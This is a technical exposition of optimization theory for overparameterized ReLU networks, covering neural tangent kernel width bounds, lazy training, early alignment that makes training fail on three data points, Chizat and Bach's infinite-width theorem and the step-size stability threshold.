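$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n} \sum_{k=1}^n v_k \max(0, w_k \cdot x).$$

The output weights $v_k$ are random signs that stay fixed, and the entries of each $w_k$ start as independent standard Gaussians. The inputs have length 1 and the targets are bounded. Because of the factor $1/\sqrt n$, the tangent kernel is now an average over the units:

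$$K_{ij} = (x_i \cdot x_j) \times (\text{fraction of units active on both } x_i \text{ and } x_j).$$

As the width grows, the initial $K$ approaches the matrix $G$ from the analysis of diverse units. From here on, $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $G$, which is positive if no two inputs are parallel. With enough random units, the smallest eigenvalue of the initial $K$ is at least $\frac34\lambda_0$.

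The weights affect $K$ only by determining which units are active on which examples. If a unit stays within a distance $R$ of its starting point, its activity on example $i$ can change only if $|w_k(0) \cdot x_i| < R$. This inner product is a standard Gaussian, so the inequality holds with probability at most $0.8R$. Each entry of $K$ therefore changes by at most $1.6R$ on average. The spectral norm of the change in $K$ is at most the sum of the absolute changes in all $m^2$ entries, which averages at most $1.6\,m^2R$. By Markov's inequality, the norm is at most $1.6\,m^2R/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $R = c\,\delta\lambda_0/m^2$ for a small constant $c$, this bound is below $\frac14\lambda_0$, so the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ stays at least $\frac12\lambda_0$.

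This estimate counts every unit that *could* switch within the distance $R$. It therefore holds for all nearby weights at once, including weights that training has fitted to the data. The proof of the 2016 theorem lacked such a step.

The other half of the argument runs from the kernel back to the units. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue has stayed above $\frac12\lambda_0$ so far. Then $\|r\|$ has shrunk at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0 t/2m}$. The speed of any one unit is at most $\|r\|/\sqrt{mn}$, so the total distance it has moved is at most

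$$\int_0^\infty \frac{\|r(0)\|}{\sqrt{mn}}\, e^{-\lambda_0 t/2m}\, dt = \frac{2\sqrt m\, \|r(0)\|}{\lambda_0 \sqrt n}.$$

The initial outputs and the targets are of order 1, so $\|r(0)\|$ is of order $\sqrt m$ and the distance is of order $m/(\lambda_0\sqrt n)$.

Now choose $n$ so large that this distance is less than $R$, and imagine the first moment at which some unit has moved as far as $R$. Until then every unit was within $R$ of its start, so the smallest eigenvalue was at least $\frac12\lambda_0$. But in that case no unit can have moved as far as $R$, which is a contradiction. So no unit ever gets that far, the kernel stays well conditioned, and $L(t) \le L(0)\,e^{-\lambda_0 t/m}$ for all time. Comparing the two distances gives the width that the theorem requires, for some constant $C$:

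$$n \ge C\, \frac{m^6}{\lambda_0^4\, \delta^3}.$$

Two factors of $1/\delta$ come from the bound on switching units, and the third guards against an unusually large initial residual.

A very wide network can fit its targets even though its units barely move. Each of the $n$ units moves by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$ and contributes to the output with a weight of $1/\sqrt n$, so its movement changes the output by an amount of order $1/n$. Gradient flow moves the units in directions that reinforce one another, so these $n$ small changes add up to a change of order 1.

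The same width is enough for gradient descent with finite steps. For the averaged loss used here, the step size must be at most of order $\lambda_0/m$, and reducing the error by a constant factor then takes at most order $m^2/\lambda_0^2$ steps. A unit can switch in the middle of a step, so Du and colleagues bound the effect of such units separately. Training the output weights as well multiplies the required width by only a logarithmic factor. Du and colleagues credit Li and Liang (2018) with the observation that most units never switch. Li and Liang's analysis required a greater width for greater accuracy, so it did not guarantee zero loss at any finite width.

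Du and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions, with random targets. Wider networks trained faster, a smaller share of their activations switched on or off, and the largest distance any unit moved was shorter.

The theorem's only condition on the targets is that they are bounded. It therefore covers random targets, which large networks are known to fit, but for the same reason it can't guarantee accuracy on new inputs. It also doesn't rule out bad minima elsewhere in weight space, but the path of gradient descent ends before it could reach them.

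### How wide is wide enough

For 1,000 perpendicular inputs and a failure probability of 0.1, the formula gives a width of about $10^{22}$ units, times the constant $C$. The required width is larger for other inputs. The smallest eigenvalue of $G$ is at most that of any two-by-two block on its diagonal, so a single pair of inputs at an angle of 0.001 radians brings $\lambda_0$ below 0.00016. This multiplies the required width by about $10^{14}$ compared with perpendicular inputs. If the two inputs have nearly the same target, the network hardly needs to distinguish them, and the extra width is an artifact of the proof method.

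Later proofs need far fewer units. The table below gives three results for two-layer networks from a survey by Tsipory and colleagues. The results are due to Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, Song and colleagues, and Montanari and Zhong. The last column uses the size of MNIST, which has 60,000 examples and 784 input dimensions. It only gives a sense of scale, because it leaves out constants, logarithms and the dependence on $\lambda_0$ and $\delta$, and MNIST does not meet all the theorems' assumptions.

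| Analysis | Width grows like | At the size of MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | $m^6$ | $5 \times 10^{28}$ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | $m^2/d$ | 4.6 million |
| Song and colleagues | $m^{5/3}/d$ | 117,000 |
| Montanari and Zhong | $m/d$ | 77 |

The last of these is about one weight per example, the same count as in Soudry and Carmon's theorem on local minima. No argument based on the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ can go below one weight per example, since $K$ is then singular. To reach this count, Montanari and Zhong multiply the network's output by a large factor, at least of order $m/\sqrt{nd}$, and assume that the inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere.

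For deep networks, the widths in the survey range from $m^{24}$, in an analysis of SGD by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, down to $m^2$, in work by Nguyen and Mondelli on networks with a single wide layer followed by layers that do not widen. Tsipory and colleagues' own result requires $m^2$ units for shallow networks and $m^3$ for deep ones. This does not improve on the earlier widths, but it allows the weights to move away from their initial values.

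Bounds on the kernel at the start of training now hold for networks closer to the minimum size. Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2020), in *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, covered deep ReLU networks with one layer of roughly $m$ units. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, reduced this to roughly $\sqrt m$ units per layer for smooth activation functions. They need the weights between the last two hidden layers to outnumber the examples, up to a factor of $\log^8 m$. That factor is about $2 \times 10^8$ for MNIST, although they say MNIST satisfies the condition when layers are as wide as the input. In their simulations of a three-layer network, the smallest eigenvalue grew in proportion to the number of weights, as the theorem predicts, so the logarithms may be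 an artefact of the proof. They also prove that gradient descent converges in such networks when it starts from specially chosen weights.

The two-way argument also works outside ordinary regression. *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026) applies it to networks that learn to solve differential equations. It compares the output gradients directly, instead of the kernels built from them, which saves a factor of about $1/\lambda_0$. The resulting condition on the width contains $1/\lambda_0^3$, with explicit constants.

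All these bounds deteriorate if $\lambda_0$ shrinks as the training set grows. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the smallest eigenvalue tends to zero with more examples, and derives its own results without assuming a positive lower bound. In a fixed dimension, the eigenvalue shrinks because new inputs must eventually fall close to old ones, but it need not shrink if the dimension grows as well. The required width can be much smaller for classification with the logistic loss, which does not require the outputs to match exact values. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Ji and Telgarsky needed a width that grows only like a power of a logarithm.

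### Lazy training

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) had already described the infinitely wide limit in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, the paper that introduced the kernel under this name. With smooth activation functions and suitably scaled weights, the kernel of an infinitely wide network converges to a fixed matrix at the start and stays constant for any finite training time. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights $\theta_0$,

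$$f(x; \theta) \approx f(x; \theta_0) + g(x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0),$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output at $\theta_0$. Training this model with the squared loss is linear regression, with the entries of $g(x)$ as the features. The loss is convex in $\theta$, so the difficulties of the original landscape disappear.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019) showed, in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, that the scale of the output can produce the same behaviour without great width. The toy network with two weights illustrates this. Let the output be $\kappa v w$ with target 1, and start at $v = 1$, $w = 0$. The kernel is $\kappa^2(v^2 + w^2)$, and gradient flow conserves $v^2 - w^2 = 1$. At the end of training $vw = 1/\kappa$, so the kernel has grown by a factor of

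$$\sqrt{1 + 4/\kappa^2}.$$

It more than doubles for $\kappa = 1$, but grows by only 2% for $\kappa = 10$ and 0.02% for $\kappa = 100$. With a larger factor on the output, the weights can reach the target by moving less. The factor $1/\sqrt n$ in a wide network likewise means that each unit needs to move very little. Dividing by $n$ instead gives a different infinite-width limit, in which the units do move.

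However, a lazy network learns almost no new features. The functions in $g(x)$ depend on the architecture and the random start, not on the targets. In the two-layer ReLU network, nearly every unit keeps responding to the same examples as at the start. Zhao says the theorems may explain why wide networks converge without explaining how networks learn features.

How much this matters depends on the architecture and the task. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, describe the lazy regime as often competitive for fully connected networks. They also report that the ratio of depth to width controls how far a network departs from the infinite-width limit. A wide network can therefore still be far from that limit if it is also deep.

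### How far the kernel moves in ordinary networks

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the kernel in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. They measured the distance between two kernels as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, treating each matrix as a vector. The kernel changed rapidly in the first two or three epochs (passes through the training data). After that it kept changing at a slower, steady rate, even when the step size stayed constant.

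To test whether the early change was useful, they trained a network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and continued training the approximation. Linearising after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error that linearising at the start did. When they linearised it after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs, the resulting model did about as well as a fully trained network, so the kernel learned by then was good enough for the rest of training.

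The infinite-width theory assumes small steps, so Fort and colleagues tested whether large steps were the cause. They repeated the comparison with the ordinary network trained at a very low learning rate after the switch. It still beat the linearised version when the switch came in the first few epochs, but not when it came later. So in these networks finite width was enough to make the early part of training nonlinear.

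The cosine measure ignores the kernel's size, which also affects how fast the network learns. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) separated changes in direction from changes in size in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*. They trained networks from small initial weights on whitened data, whose inputs are rescaled to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. The kernel's eigenvectors changed early, while the kernel was still small and before the loss had fallen noticeably. After that, the kernel mainly grew in size. They call this silent alignment. The trained network then computes the same function as kernel regression with its final kernel, not its initial one. The effect is weaker when the data are not whitened.

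A two-layer linear network with output $v^\top W x$ shows why the kernel comes to favour the target. Its tangent kernel is

$$K_{ij} = \|v\|^2 (x_i \cdot x_j) + (W x_i) \cdot (W x_j).$$

When the initial weights are small, the layers tend to line up so that $W \approx v u^\top$ for some unit vector $u$. The second term is then $f(x_i) f(x_j)/\|v\|^2$, a rank-one matrix whose eigenvector is the vector of the network's outputs. As the outputs approach the targets, this eigenvector approaches the target vector. The kernel therefore grows most in the direction the network still has to learn, which speeds up training.

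Other experiments on this alignment have had mixed results. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) found that with larger learning rates, more of the target vector came to lie along the kernel's leading eigenvectors, which are learned fastest. But *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) reports that alignment with the labels barely changed in dense and convolutional networks on CIFAR-4, and concludes that other effects dominated there. This suggests that a kernel can change considerably without becoming more aligned with the labels.

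In language models the full kernel is too large to compute. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, avoided this by splitting the squared gradient of the loss into factors that they could measure cheaply:

$$\|\nabla_\theta L\|^2 = \|\nabla_f L\|^2 \cdot \operatorname{tr}(K) \cdot \chi.$$

Here $\nabla_f L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. The last factor, $\chi$, is a weighted average of the kernel's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of those eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue's weight is the share of $\nabla_f L$ that lies along its eigenvector. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, $\chi$ starts at 0.5 if the two error components are equal. By time 4.6 it has fallen to 0.01, because nearly all the remaining error lies along the slow eigenvector.

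In transformers with the Llama 2 architecture, trained on short stories and on predicting the pixels of images, $\chi$ fell by orders of magnitude during training. It fell further in larger models, which also reached lower losses. Meanwhile the trace of the kernel grew, which offset roughly one order of magnitude of the decline. The growth partly made up for slow learning in directions with small eigenvalues. A lazy network lacks this compensation, and in models where only the last layer was trainable, the trace stayed constant. The models were trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the product describes what a small gradient-descent step would have achieved at each point, not the progress of the actual updates.

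### Which part of the proof fails

When the kernel moves, the residual equation remains exact, and the bound on the loss through the smallest eigenvalue still holds. But if the kernel moves too far, the lower bound on its smallest eigenvalue at the start no longer carries over to later times. Du and colleagues need $\|K(t) - K(0)\|$ to stay below $\frac14\lambda_0$, which is at most $\frac18$. The largest eigenvalue of $K$ can be of order $m$, so a change that is tiny compared with the whole kernel can exceed this limit. Beyond it, the smallest eigenvalue may have risen, stayed the same or dropped to zero, and the argument does not show which. The bound on how far the units move then fails too, because it assumes that the error shrinks at the guaranteed rate.

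Training may still succeed. In the linear network above, the kernel changes mostly by growing, and adding a matrix with no negative eigenvalues cannot lower the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. The argument can also start later than the first step. For shallow networks, Tsipory and colleagues start it when they switch off the noise. By then the loss is low and the kernel is still well conditioned with high probability, so the weights move little from then on, however far they have already travelled. *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) similarly uses a bound on the smallest eigenvalue to prove fast convergence within a region of weight space at finite width. Fort and colleagues found that linearised training works well once the kernel has passed its early, rapid phase, which makes a later start plausible for ordinary networks.

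Fewer studies measure the smallest eigenvalue itself. Cosine distances, traces and alignment with the labels depend mostly on the large eigenvalues, so they could look normal even if the smallest one collapsed. In a shallow network, Tsipory and colleagues tracked the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between hidden-layer outputs. This matrix is the part of $K$ that comes from the output weights, so its smallest eigenvalue is a lower bound on that of $K$. With noise, the output gradients turned well away from their initial directions, but this eigenvalue stayed clearly above zero. At least in that experiment, the network left the lazy regime but kept the property that the lazy proofs depend on.

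## Three data points on which the units align and training fails

In the shallow network that Tsipory and colleagues measured, the smallest eigenvalue stayed above zero after training had left the lazy regime. But Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, describe sets of three training examples on which gradient flow from small weights ends at a positive loss, however many units the network has. The units that matter all turn to nearly the same direction before the loss starts to fall, and the kernel's rank becomes too low to remove the rest of the error. Training destroys the diversity of the units in this case, which answers Xie, Liang and Song's question for these data.

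### Why small units turn before they grow

Consider the two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained on the squared loss. Under gradient flow, each unit obeys

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = v_k D_k, \qquad \frac{dv_k}{dt} = w_k \cdot D_k, \qquad D_k = \frac1m \sum_{i:\, w_k \cdot x_i > 0} (y_i - f(x_i))\, x_i.$$

The vector $D_k$ adds up the inputs on which the unit is active, weighted by the errors that remain. Gradient flow conserves $v_k^2 - \|w_k\|^2$ for every unit. If the two sizes are equal at the start, they stay equal, and $v_k$ never changes sign. The direction $u_k = w_k/\|w_k\|$ and the length then follow

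$$\frac{du_k}{dt} = \pm\big(D_k - (u_k \cdot D_k)\,u_k\big), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\|w_k\| = \pm\, u_k \cdot D_k,$$

where the sign is that of $v_k$. The length of the unit does not appear on the right-hand side of either equation. A short unit therefore turns as fast as a long one, but it needs more time to reach a length at which it affects the output. If the weights start at a scale $\rho$, that time grows like $\log(1/\rho)$, so for small enough $\rho$ the turning is over first.

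During this period the output is close to zero, and $D_k$ depends only on which examples activate the unit:

$$D(u) = \frac1m \sum_{i:\, u \cdot x_i > 0} y_i x_i.$$

A unit with a positive output weight (a positive unit, for short) then climbs the function

$$G(u) = u \cdot D(u) = \frac1m \sum_i y_i \max(0, u \cdot x_i)$$

on the sphere of directions, and a negative unit descends it. $G$ measures how well the unit's output correlates with the targets. A unit stops turning when it points along its own $D(u)$ or directly against it. Boursier and Flammarion call a non-zero $D(u)$ extremal if it, or its negative, activates exactly the examples that $u$ does. Each activation pattern has at most one extremal vector, and most have none, so units that start in all directions end up in a few.

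Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly first described this early alignment in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (2018). Their argument assumes infinitely small starting weights. Min, Mallada and Vidal point out in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2024) that this assumption leaves open whether the units finish turning before they grow, since the early phase lasts only about $\log(1/\rho)$.

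Boursier and Flammarion's first theorem settles this for a finite starting scale. Each $w_k$ and $v_k$ starts with a size of order $\rho/\sqrt n$, with $|v_k| \ge \|w_k\|$. At a certain time proportional to $\log(1/\rho)$, all the weights are still small, and almost every unit either points along an extremal vector, up to an error that vanishes with $\rho$, or is inactive on every example. The exceptions are units that start out pointing almost exactly opposite to the direction they should turn toward, which can take arbitrarily long to turn. The theorem assumes that the data are generic, that the function $G$ has no saddle points (which is always true for two-dimensional inputs), and that a unit whose weights reach zero stays there. How small $\rho$ must be depends on the data but not on the number of units.

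### The three points

Their second theorem concerns inputs in the plane. There are three examples, and for some $\eta < \frac16$ their entries and targets must lie in these ranges:

| Example | First entry of the input | Second entry | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, $x_1$ | above $-1$, at most $-1+\eta$ | $1$ to $1+\eta$ | $1$ to $1+\eta$ |
| middle, $x_2$ | $-\eta$ to $\eta$ | $1-\eta$ to $1+\eta$ | above $0$, at most $\eta$ |
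| right, $x_3$ | at least $1-\eta$, below $1$ | $1$ to $1+\eta$ | $1$ to $1+\eta$ |

Let $\beta^*$ be the least-squares solution, the vector for which $\beta^* \cdot x$ best fits the targets. There is a threshold $\tilde\rho > 0$ that depends only on the data, such that for every $\rho < \tilde\rho$ and every number of units, the weights converge to a limit where $f(x_i) = \beta^* \cdot x_i$ on all three examples. The final loss is positive because no linear function fits such data exactly. This result requires at least one positive unit that is active on some example. Without one, the network's output can never be positive, and the loss is even higher. The conditions on the data hold on a set of positive volume, so the failure does not depend on a coincidence in the numbers.

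Take the inputs $(-0.9, 1)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.9, 1)$ with targets $1$, $0.1$ and $1$. The constant second entry gives each unit an adjustable offset, so in effect the network must fit a V-shaped function of one variable $z$. Two units can do it exactly:

$$f(z) = \max\!\left(0, \tfrac{19}{18}z + \tfrac1{20}\right) + \max\!\left(0, -\tfrac{19}{18}z + \tfrac1{20}\right).$$

The best linear fit is the constant $0.7$. It misses the targets by $0.3$, $0.6$ and $0.3$, which gives a loss of $0.09$.

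The next table shows what happens to a positive unit early in training. It depends only on which points activate the unit.

| Unit active on | Share of all directions | $D(u)$ |
|---|---|---|
| all three points | 27% | $(0,\ 0.70)$ |
| middle and right | 12% | $(0.30,\ 0.37)$ |
| right only | 12% | $(0.30,\ 0.33)$ |
| none | 27% | $(0,\ 0)$ |

A unit that is active only on the right point turns towards $(0.30, 0.33)$, but a unit pointing in that direction is active on all three points, so its pattern changes on the way. The same happens to a unit that is active on the middle and right points. The patterns with the left point in place of the right one are mirror images of these. Only $(0, 0.70)$ lies within its own pattern, so it is the only extremal vector, and every positive unit that is active on at least one point turns towards the vertical.

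If $|v_k| = \|w_k\|$, the slowest unit, which starts on the verge of inactivity, is active on all three points by about $t = 5.7$. If $|v_k|$ is larger, the unit turns faster. With $\rho = 0.001$, the output only becomes noticeable at about $t = 10$. Width doesn't help because a million units would align just as quickly as ten.

Once a unit is active on all three points, the horizontal entry of its weight vector stops changing, because $D$ has no horizontal part. The vertical entry and the unit's output weight grow together like $e^{0.7t}$. By the time the weight vector is a thousand times its initial length, it is within roughly a thousandth of a radian of vertical. The positive units then act as a single unit whose output $p$ is the same at every point. This output obeys $dp/dt \approx 2p(0.7 - p)$, so it rises to $0.7$ and stops. Meanwhile, the negative units turn away from the data and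 shrink.

### Where the remaining error lies

For units that are active on all three points, the tangent kernel is

$$K_{ij} = x_i^\top \Big( \sum_k \big(v_k^2 I + w_k w_k^\top\big) \Big)\, x_j.$$

The matrix in the middle is two by two, so $K$ has rank 2 at most, but there are three examples. In the limit of small $\rho$, the kernel at the end of training has eigenvalues $4.2$, $1.13$ and $0$, with eigenvectors $(1,1,1)$, $(-1,0,1)$ and $(1,-2,1)$. The residual is

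$$(-0.3,\ 0.6,\ -0.3) = -0.3\,(1, -2, 1),$$

which lies entirely along the eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. The loss starts at $0.335$. Training removes the part of the error along $(1,1,1)$, which accounts for $0.245$ of this, and leaves the part along $(1,-2,1)$ at its initial $0.09$.

The kernel had full rank at the start. When many units point evenly in all directions, its smallest eigenvalue is about 7% of its largest, although both are tiny because they scale with $\rho^2$. Xie, Liang and Song's discrepancy shows the same change. It is close to zero for many random units, but its square is $\frac16$, the largest possible value in the plane, for the units that still contribute at the end. These changes happen within one run on fixed data, unlike the gradual loss of diversity in networks whose task keeps changing.

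Near the bad end point, the loss also converges exponentially fast, but to $0.09$ instead of zero. Xie, Liang and Song wanted the squared gradient to be at least a constant times the loss. The last part of Boursier and Flammarion's proof uses a similar inequality, with the loss replaced by the amount by which it exceeds $0.09$.

If $|v_k| > \|w_k\|$ for every unit at the start, the end point is a local minimum. If the two are equal, some units may end at exactly zero, which makes the end point a saddle because moving such a unit in a suitable direction would lower the loss. Lee and colleagues' theorem on avoiding saddles doesn't rule this out, because it requires a continuous gradient and the ReLU loss has kinks.

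The best linear fit is the kind of bad minimum that Christof and Kowalczyk found in nearly all training problems, but their theorem did not show whether training reaches it. On these three points, training does reach it from every small enough initialization of the kind Boursier and Flammarion's theorem allows. If the initial weights are larger, of order $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $\rho n^{-1/2}$, a wide enough network trains lazily and reaches zero loss on the same data and the same loss surface.

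Boursier and Flammarion also ran gradient descent with 200,000 units, for two million steps of size $0.001$. The inputs were $-0.75$, $-0.5$ and $0.125$, with targets $1.1$, $0.1$ and $0.8$. These data fall outside the theorem's conditions, but the network still ended at the best linear fit, with a loss of about $0.088$.

### The infinite-width theorem

This failure is surprising because a well-known theorem seems to rule it out. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) studies networks so wide that a distribution $\mu$ over all possible units can replace the list of units. The output is an average over $\mu$ and therefore linear in $\mu$, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in $\mu$. Gradient flow can still get stuck, because it moves and rescales existing units but cannot create one in an empty direction.

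Gradient descent can get stuck at a stationary point that is not a global minimum. At such a point, adding a small amount of any unit already in the network would not lower the loss to first order, but adding a small amount of some new unit would. At a global minimum, no possible unit would lower the loss to first order.

Chizat and Bach proved that if the flow converges, its limit is a global minimum, under these conditions:

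- Scaling all of a unit's weights by a factor $c > 0$ multiplies its output by $c^2$, as with a ReLU unit whose two layers both train.
- The unit's output is a differentiable function of its weights, and the derivative does not change too abruptly.
- The loss is convex and smooth in the output.
- The starting distribution covers all directions. Formally, every continuous path from a small sphere around the origin to a larger one must meet a unit.
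- A technical regularity condition holds, which they consider unimportant in practice.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the flow settles near a distribution that is not optimal, so that adding units in some set of directions would lower the loss. One can choose this set so that the flow along its boundary points inwards. Any unit inside then stays inside, and because of the scaling property its length grows exponentially, which eventually drives the flow away from the supposed limit. The argument needs at least one unit in the set, and the smoothness condition guarantees one. Under that condition the flow deforms the space of units continuously, so it cannot leave a gap in the directions covered at any finite time, though a gap may appear in the limit.

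They assume convergence because they could not prove it, and the theorem gives no bound on the width or training time. In their experiments, moderate widths were enough. When the inputs were normally distributed and the targets came from a ReLU network with 4 units, training failed with 5 units and succeeded with 10 and 100.

An ordinary ReLU unit violates the differentiability condition. Chizat and Bach avoid this by writing each incoming weight as a signed square, $\theta|\theta|$, and fixing the signs of the outputs. But this doesn't seem to be enough on a finite training set, since the output on each example still has a kink where the unit switches on. Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks*, uses the usual weights and places the smoothness requirement on the data. When a unit turns slightly, the inputs that start or stop activating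 it must have a small total probability. A finite set of examples fails this condition because the unit gains or loses a whole example at once.

Wojtowytsch also weakens the assumption of convergence. If the function that gives the effect of adding each possible unit converges to a single limit, then the loss tends to its lowest possible value. This result also relies on a technical regularity condition, which he verifies for two-dimensional inputs and shows can fail in dimension eight or more.

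### How a gap opens among the directions

On the three points, coverage breaks at the line where the right-hand point switches on. Consider two positive units that start on either side of this line, both inactive on the other two points. The unit on the inactive side has $D = 0$ and never moves. The unit on the active side turns away from the line at about $0.45$ radians per unit of time, however close to it the unit started, so a gap opens between the two immediately. After 5.7 units of time, every positive unit points either within 48 degrees of straight up or within 48 degrees of straight down, where it is inactive. No positive units point in the directions in between, even if the network has infinitely many units.

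Training needs positive units in these directions. Once the output has settled at $0.7$, a positive unit pointing along $(1, 0)$ would raise the output at the right-hand point, where it is too low, and leave the other two unchanged. Its length would grow like $e^{0.09t}$, so it could become a thousand times longer in a time of about 77. Chizat and Bach's escape argument would apply if such a unit remained, but none does. Negative units pointing that way would raise the loss, so they shrink.

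The two results are therefore compatible. With smooth units or smoothly distributed data, neighbouring units turn at similar speeds, and in an infinitely wide network some units are still turning at any given time. Boursier and Flammarion's result requires both units with a kink and a finite data set.

Changes to the set-up confirm that the outcome depends heavily on coverage. According to Boursier and Flammarion, leaky ReLU units on the same three points reach zero loss at infinite width, because units that would otherwise be inactive turn slowly and keep the directions covered. With any finite number of leaky units, however, training still fails if the starting weights are small enough, and how small they must be depends on the width. Training on the three points also succeeds if some units start with $|v_k| < \|w_k\|$, because some output weights then change sign during the early phase,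 which supplies positive units in the missing directions.

That remedy does not work in general. In another experiment, they drew 40 inputs between $-1$ and $1$, generated the targets with a network of eight units, and let the relative sizes of $v_k$ and $\|w_k\|$ vary at random. The units still covered all directions at the end of the early phase, but gaps had appeared by the time the first group of units grew. The network's output then matched that of a network with one unit, later about four, and finally five. It never learned two small bumps in the target because no units remained in the narrow ranges of directions needed to produce them.

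### When alignment does no harm

Training can succeed even when the kernel lacks full rank. Min and colleagues studied classification with two classes, where inputs from the same class have positive inner products and inputs from different classes have negative ones. When training starts from small weights with $|v_k| = \|w_k\|$, every positive unit becomes active on exactly the positive examples or on no examples, and every negative unit does the same with the negative examples. This takes time of order $\log m/\sqrt\mu$, where $\mu$ is the smallest cosine between two inputs after flipping the sign of every input in the negative class. If each class has at least one active unit, the loss then falls to zero at rate $1/t$, and the matrix of incoming weights becomes nearly rank 2.

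With many examples per class, the kernel has eigenvalues equal to zero here as well. The difference is in the signs of the errors. With the logistic or exponential loss, every example in a class always pushes the output the same way, and since the inputs have positive inner products, their contributions to $D$ cannot cancel. In the three-point regression, the middle point's error has the opposite sign to the others, and

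$$-0.3\,x_1 + 0.6\,x_2 - 0.3\,x_3 = 0.$$

Min and colleagues' guarantee requires very small starting weights, whose scale shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. It is an open question whether early alignment can also make classification fail, though Boursier and Flammarion expect that it can.

### When a poor fit is the better solution

Training reaches simple solutions in these examples. On the three points it finds the best fit that a single unit can give, and on the 40 points it seems to find close to the best fit that five can give. If the dip at the middle point were noise, the constant $0.7$ would probably predict new data better than the V-shaped function.

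Boursier and Flammarion (2024) proved this for targets of the form $y = \beta \cdot x + \text{noise}$ in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. Once the number of examples exceeds a multiple of $d^3 \log d$, gradient flow from small weights converges with high probability, at any width, to a function made of two ReLU pieces. One piece is the least-squares fit to the examples with $\beta \cdot x \ge 0$, the other is the least-squares fit to the rest, and together they are nearly linear. The network does not fit the noise, although it has enough units to do so. Its expected error on new data exceeds the noise level by an amount of order $d/m$.

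More data strengthens the alignment. As the number of examples grows, $D(u)$ approaches its average over the data distribution for all directions at once, with an error of order $\sqrt{d \log m / m}$. For a linear target and symmetric inputs, this average has only two extremal vectors, pointing in opposite directions. With few examples there can be many more. If the inputs are mutually perpendicular, which requires $m \le d$, the number of extremal vectors grows like $2^m$, so many directions can survive the early phase. An unproved conjecture is that a moderately over-parameterised network then stays diverse until the end of training.

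The theorem requires some artificial conditions, notably that no input lies close to the plane perpendicular to $\beta$. In experiments without these conditions, 10,000 units were trained with SGD on Gaussian inputs in five dimensions. Up to roughly 3,000 examples, the network fitted the training data exactly and did much worse on new data than least squares. Beyond that it stopped fitting the noise, and the test loss fell close to the noise level, even though the network had about 20 weights per example at the threshold. The absolute cosine between a unit and the least-squares direction was below $0.9$ for 69% of the units with 500 examples, and above $0.9$ for 91% with 5,000. The few units that remained unaligned fitted some individual points, so the training loss ended slightly below that of least squares.

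This also fits with Wojtowytsch's theorem, because with unlimited data the lowest achievable loss is the noise level, and the linear function attains it. A bad minimum of the training loss can therefore be close to a global minimum of the expected loss. In the three-point example, however, the targets contain no noise, so the dip that the trained network misses is real. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that a starting scale between the two extremes may work best in practice, but they have no theory for that range.

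Boursier and Flammarion saw similar behaviour with Adam, with a more complex target and with a smooth activation function. The result with the smooth activation suggests that 10,000 units are too few for the infinite-width guarantee to take effect. Others have argued that large step sizes prevent networks from fitting noisy one-dimensional data exactly. In Boursier and Flammarion's experiments, the network still failed to fit the noise when the steps were very small, so step size cannot be the only cause. Diffusion models, and transformers trained to solve regression problems from examples in their input, also stop fitting their training data exactly once there is enough of it. Boursier and Flammarion leave open whether early alignment, step size or something else is responsible in those models.

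## The step size and the largest eigenvalue of the kernel

Most of the results so far hold for gradient flow, or for steps small enough to approximate it. Practitioners use much larger steps, and gradient descent with large steps cannot settle at some of the minima that gradient flow could reach. Which minima it can settle at depends on the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, whereas Xie, Liang and Song studied the smallest.

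### The stability threshold

On the one-dimensional loss $L = \frac12 S x^2$, whose curvature is $S$, gradient descent repeats

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta S)\, x_t.$$

If $\eta S$ is below 1, $x$ shrinks steadily to zero. If it is between 1 and 2, $x$ changes sign at every step but still shrinks. Above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last. For example, with $\eta = 0.25$ and $S = 9$, each step multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta S = -1.25$, and $x$ grows about ninefold in ten steps. Gradient descent therefore converges only if $S < 2/\eta$. With many weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, must be below $2/\eta$.

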